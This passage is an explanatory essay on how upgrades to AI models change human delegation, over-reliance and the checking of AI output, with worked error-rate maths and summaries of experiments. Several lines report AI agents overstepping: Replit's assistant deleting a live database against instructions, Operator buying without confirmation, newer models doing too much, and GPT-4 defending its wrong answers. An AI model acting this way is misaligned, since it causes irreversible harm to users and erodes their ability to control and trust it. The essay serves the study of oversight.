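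Some model updates still break things that used to work. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, with GPT-5.5 on the same workflows. Both did worse than GPT-5.5, by between 4 and 9 points, even though Sol beat it on seven of eight public agent tests and Terra on six of seven. Toloka reviewed the 153 workflows whose results had changed most. In two thirds of the regressions, the new model had either done too much, such as opening a duplicate support ticket, or written a wrong value.

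Users who keep their old prompting habits can also miss some of the improvement in a new model. Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes* describes two experiments with about 37,000 prompts in all. In some cases, nearly half of the gain from a newer model came from people changing how they wrote their prompts. How much this mattered varied a great deal by task, so users can't assume that a new model does or doesn't require new habits.

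People may also check a better model less. The recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on each application, and Vafa and colleagues suspect that a strong model's successes make people too confident in everything else it does. Neither study followed the same people through an upgrade, so neither could measure how much of the AI's improvement is lost when people check less.

### More work, and work with more at stake

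As models improve, people delegate more to them. *Vibe Coding* gives some figures. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI generates, and engineers approve, 75% of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. Agents at the payments company Stripe now produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week with no human-written code.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability a task requires depends on whether a person stands between the AI's output and its effects. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working by itself. Suppose that agent makes 10 errors in 100 tasks and a reviewer catches 8, so 2 reach customers. If a better agent makes only 5 errors and the company drops the reviewer as a result, all 5 reach customers, which is more than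 before the model improved.

An agent that can act can do more damage than a chatbot that gives bad advice. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it.

Their own tests give some reason for optimism. On the customer service tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models broke them least often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

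If people delegate more tasks, and more important ones, as quickly as errors become rarer, the total harm won't fall. This can happen in Gans's model, but only evidence on actual use can show whether it is happening.

Counts of incidents don't show whether the cost is shrinking. In 2023, lawyers in New York submitted briefs that cited six fictitious cases, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention, and courts have found many more such filings since. But more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opposing lawyers know to look for invented citations. Suppose lawyers draft 1,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts detect a quarter of those, or 5 filings. A few years later, lawyers draft 20,000, the rate has dropped to 0.5%, and courts detect half, or 50 filings. Known incidents have risen tenfold, although each filing is a quarter as likely to contain an invented case.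 The total number of filings with invented cases has also risen, from 20 to 100, so the problem could be worse for courts even though the tools have become safer.

### What the evidence can settle

Newer models have repeatedly made fewer mistakes than older ones on tests with fixed questions. The business cases, programming trials and visual puzzles all suggest that tasks are moving inside the frontier, some of them within a year. But nobody has measured, for any model, what share of an ordinary week's work is still outside it.

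*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, found that studies typically test models well behind the best available. The paper notes that this doesn't make the findings wrong, since a newer model might fail in the same way, and that only repeating the tests would show whether it does. GPT-4 misled consultants on the brand case in 2023. Whether a current model would mislead them or solve the case for them is an open question that a firm could answer in an afternoon.

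Measuring the effect on people will be harder because it requires a group that works without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. As AI becomes more useful, the people who rely on it most become the least willing to work without it, so the unaided baseline is likely to disappear first in the jobs where delegation is most common.

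## Ways to keep delegation within AI's competence

A firm can test whether a current model can do a particular job by giving the model past jobs of that kind and counting the failures. These should be jobs that the firm's staff finished months ago and whose right answers are now known. The firm doesn't have to wait for a published trial.

### Testing on finished work

Suppose an accounts office takes 20 old expense claims, removes the decisions and has an AI system decide them again. It gets all 20 right. If the system fails on a share f of such claims, the chance of n correct ones in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that fits a clean run at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

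f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 trials, f is about 14%, so the system could still get one claim in seven wrong.

| Trials | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Few offices have 299 old cases of one type with answers they trust. Small tests are much better at showing that an AI system does a task badly than at confirming that it does the task well. A system that fails three times in ten has less than one chance in 1,000 of completing 20 trials without a failure.

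The office should draw the claims at random, because the ones that people remember are rarely typical. It should avoid claims whose answers have become public, since the model may have learned them in training. It needs to know how often its own staff got these claims wrong. If they made mistakes on 15%, a system that fails on 14% is no worse. After a model update, the office can rerun the same claims.

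Morris and colleagues suggest that developers help users delegate within a model's competence by publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, offering tutorials that demonstrate them, and having models decline tasks they are bad at and recommend another model. They haven't tested any of these ideas, and they concede that the information might confuse people.

### Teaching people where a model fails

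General training has a poor record. Neither BCG's prompting overview nor the 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan stopped people from accepting wrong answers. Narrower training teaches people the specific ways a particular model fails.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching users where a model makes mistakes. Their software grouped the questions the model got wrong and described what each group had in common, and they taught users these descriptions. The training helped people classify images with an older vision system, but it didn't make them more accurate on exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

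Some of the descriptions were probably poor. Stringham and colleagues took failure patterns they already knew and scored from 1 to 5 how well several methods recovered them. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25. Showing a stronger model all the mistakes and asking what they had in common sometimes scored close to 4 or above.

The 2023 trial also measured whether people answered more questions correctly, but someone who rightly decides not to ask the AI may still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen anticipated its failures better the second time. But no group repeated the questions without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions again. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology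 or their friends.

The lesson also made people's predictions worse on some subjects. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied the lesson's warnings too broadly.

As models improve, there may be fewer weak spots to teach users about. Stringham and colleagues looked for school maths skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so a user who knew about that weakness would still have no warning of most of GPT-4o's mistakes.

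### When to delegate and check

Even a well-measured failure rate doesn't settle whether to delegate. That also depends on how long the task takes, how good the person's checks are and how much a missed error costs. With everything in minutes, the expected costs are:

- doing the task alone: S = w + h × L
- delegating without a check: e × L
- delegating with a check: k + e × d × S + e × (1 − d) × L

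Here w is the time the task takes a person, h is the person's own error rate, and L is the loss from a missed error. The AI's error rate is e, a check takes k minutes, and d is the chance that the check finds an error. The rule assumes that a person who finds an error redoes the whole task, and it leaves out the time spent writing the request.

Suppose a task takes an hour, the person gets it wrong 5% of the time, and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. Doing it alone takes an average of 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 90 minutes. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a 15-minute check finds 80% of its errors, and the person redoes the task alone when the check finds one, delegating takes an average of 15 + 0.16 × 90 + 0.04 × 600, or about 53 minutes. The table gives the average times for other error rates and for a weaker check.

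| AI's error rate | Alone | Delegate, no check | Delegate, check finds 80% | Delegate, check finds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| 14% | 90 | 84 | 42 | 70 |
| 20% | 90 | 120 | 53 | 94 |
| 50% | 90 | 300 | 111 | 213 |

At a 20% error rate, delegating is worthwhile only if the check finds at least 44% of the errors. At 5%, the weak check isn't worth doing. The 14% row shows the highest error rate that is still plausible after 20 trials without an error, and even at that rate delegating is slightly better than working alone.

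The hardest number to know is d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, because people don't see the errors they miss. A team can estimate it by secretly adding a few outputs with known errors to the ones under review and counting how many the reviewer finds.

### Deciding before the AI answers

A person who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion.

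*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others got the suggestion immediately with an explanation, or worked without AI.

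| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right was roughly 72% with an explanation and 67% with forcing, so forcing probably also led people to reject some good suggestions.

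Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects people to abandon everyday products that demand this effort, though doctors and lawyers might accept it.

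Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people in Spain to judge from witness testimony how likely defendants were to be guilty. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its assessment first judged less accurately than those who gave their own view first. Many public offices also show the computer's assessment first. Officials in Catalonia see a computer's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

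When people judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence that first judgement, but they may still abandon a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) studied this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, and its accuracy then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then revise it.

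Deciding before seeing the AI's advice didn't protect participants as the AI got worse. Those who decided first got 52% of the last ten recordings right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

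An AI that is always wrong is an extreme test, and the last ten recordings also paired the sounds with the wrong images. Still, the result is consistent with a smaller study of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). When their first answer differed from the AI's, participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own, and 36% if they were most confident. Answering first therefore gives people little protection against the AI's errors when they doubt their own answer.

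Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in 373 participants' judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Deciding before consulting the AI seems most worthwhile on tasks people do well alone and know they do well.

### Showing how sure the model is

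*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make people weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. A simple way to show reliability is to put a confidence figure beside each answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by displaying a percentage whenever the simulated AI was unsure. People who saw it did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

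Whether displaying an AI's confidence can help depends on how well the confidence figure tracks errors. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong and the display marks 30 as doubtful. If the marks are good, those 30 might include 16 of the wrong answers, so a person could find most of the errors by checking less than a third of the answers. If the marks are no better than chance, the 30 include about six wrong answers, and the person is less careful with the other 70, of which about 14 are wrong.

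Some current models would give nearly useless confidence ratings. In Princeton's tests, the most accurate agent's confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Users can check this for their own work by testing a model on old tasks, asking how confident it is in each answer as a percentage, and seeing whether the wrong answers got lower percentages.

A general reliability figure can also do harm once it is out of date. The participants in the heart sound experiment had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues think this may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

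General warnings that AI makes mistakes probably add little. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults, conducted in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, in which 70% already believed that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Participants disliked notices saying that AI can be wrong and preferred reminders to check the results. Some wanted to know which categories of answer were more reliable, which would help them decide what to delegate.

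### Evidence from outside the chat

GPT-4 generated arguments for its wrong answer when BCG's consultants questioned it, so Walsh passes on the advice to check facts outside the chat. The researchers did not test that advice, but it makes sense because a source the model didn't write can contradict the model's answer.

In the Google survey, 75% of the 890 people who gave usable answers said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources. These self-reports may overstate how much people check. Another 11% said they checked output that looked suspicious, which, as Kelley and colleagues point out, would miss errors that are hard to spot. Some respondents had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system, and others thought that checking defeated the purpose of using AI.

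Checking AI output may not be worthwhile when it takes as long as doing the task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, adding up the distances along a suggested route through a network is easier than finding the shortest route. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people did this kind of task with suggestions that were sometimes wrong, and a second study used spelling and grammar corrections. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more.

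People can often make the output easier to check by asking for it in a different form. A summary that gives a page number for each claim takes minutes to verify, and a spreadsheet with working formulas is easier to trace than a table of finished numbers. However, a summary can still leave out something important even if every page reference is correct.

### A second model as critic

Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to use separate "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. A second model can check every answer cheaply, without the boredom a human checker might feel, but it helps only where it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

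Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32 questions, and a person who investigates those will find 16 of the first model's 20 errors. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, they disagree on 20 questions, and the person finds only 10. The models agree on the other 80 questions, and 10 of those answers are wrong.

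The correlation of 0.42 between the two leading models on software tasks suggests that real models share some weaknesses. A critic can also be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did.

People tend to treat agreement between models as strong evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams who answered questions with advice from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team did not take the correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of the teams that had been right abandoned their answer. A second model is therefore more useful for finding disagreements to investigate than for confirming an answer.

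### Keeping the doubtful steps

A task may fall outside the frontier because of only one or two steps that the AI does badly. For example, if an agent gets each of 19 steps right 99.9% of the time but a twentieth step right only 40% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly 39% of the time. If a person does the weak step and gets it right 95% of the time, the success rate rises to 93%.

To do this, the person has to know which step is weak, so it helps to test steps separately on old work. The person's step also has to come before the work that depends on it. In the report on ten competitors, a manager could compare the ten profit figures with the published accounts before the agent built the spreadsheet. That would take a few minutes and catch the half-year figure.

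BCG's centaurs divided the brand case in a similar way by keeping the analysis for themselves.

Some AI tools now show users a plan before starting work, so people can take over a step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts would make people read such plans more critically. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group was asked about the plan's hidden assumptions, another was asked how the result would change if a key step were different, a third got both prompts, and a fourth got none.

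The group that considered assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only against the group that imagined a different step, not against the group without prompts. In a further analysis that adjusted for participants' traits, it was less accurate than the group without prompts. The paper's abstract recommends the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing over-reliance, a stronger claim than these results support.

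### The cost of too much caution

Anything that makes people doubt wrong answers can make them doubt right ones too. Training people to spot AI-generated images has often made them more suspicious of real photographs. But *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that a brief lesson from experts on the flaws in AI-generated images made analysts more accurate on real ones. Judging AI's work is a different task, but a trial of either kind of training has to count both how often people accept what is wrong and how often they reject what is right, because a course that taught people to reject everything would eliminate over-reliance but also make them reject correct answers.

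To see what that would mean under the decision rule, suppose someone has 100 tasks. The AI's error rate is 5% on 90 of them and 50% on the other ten. Each task takes 90 minutes to do alone, and a 15-minute check finds 80% of the AI's errors.

| Policy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do everything alone | 150 hours |
| Delegate everything, no checks | 95 hours |
| Delegate everything and check it | 55 hours |
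| Delegate and check the 90, do the ten alone | 52 hours |

Refusing to delegate takes 98 hours more than the best policy, and delegating too much takes about three and a half hours more if the person checks well. But if a missed error added 100 hours instead of ten and the checks found only 40% of errors, doing everything alone would take slightly less time than delegating everything.

People in the experiments also under-relied on AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4, which did much better working alone.

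The same guidance on using AI won't suit everyone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, some strong teams rejected too much correct AI advice and some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice, while teams in the middle struck the best balance. A warning to be more careful with AI would help those weak teams but make the strong ones do worse.
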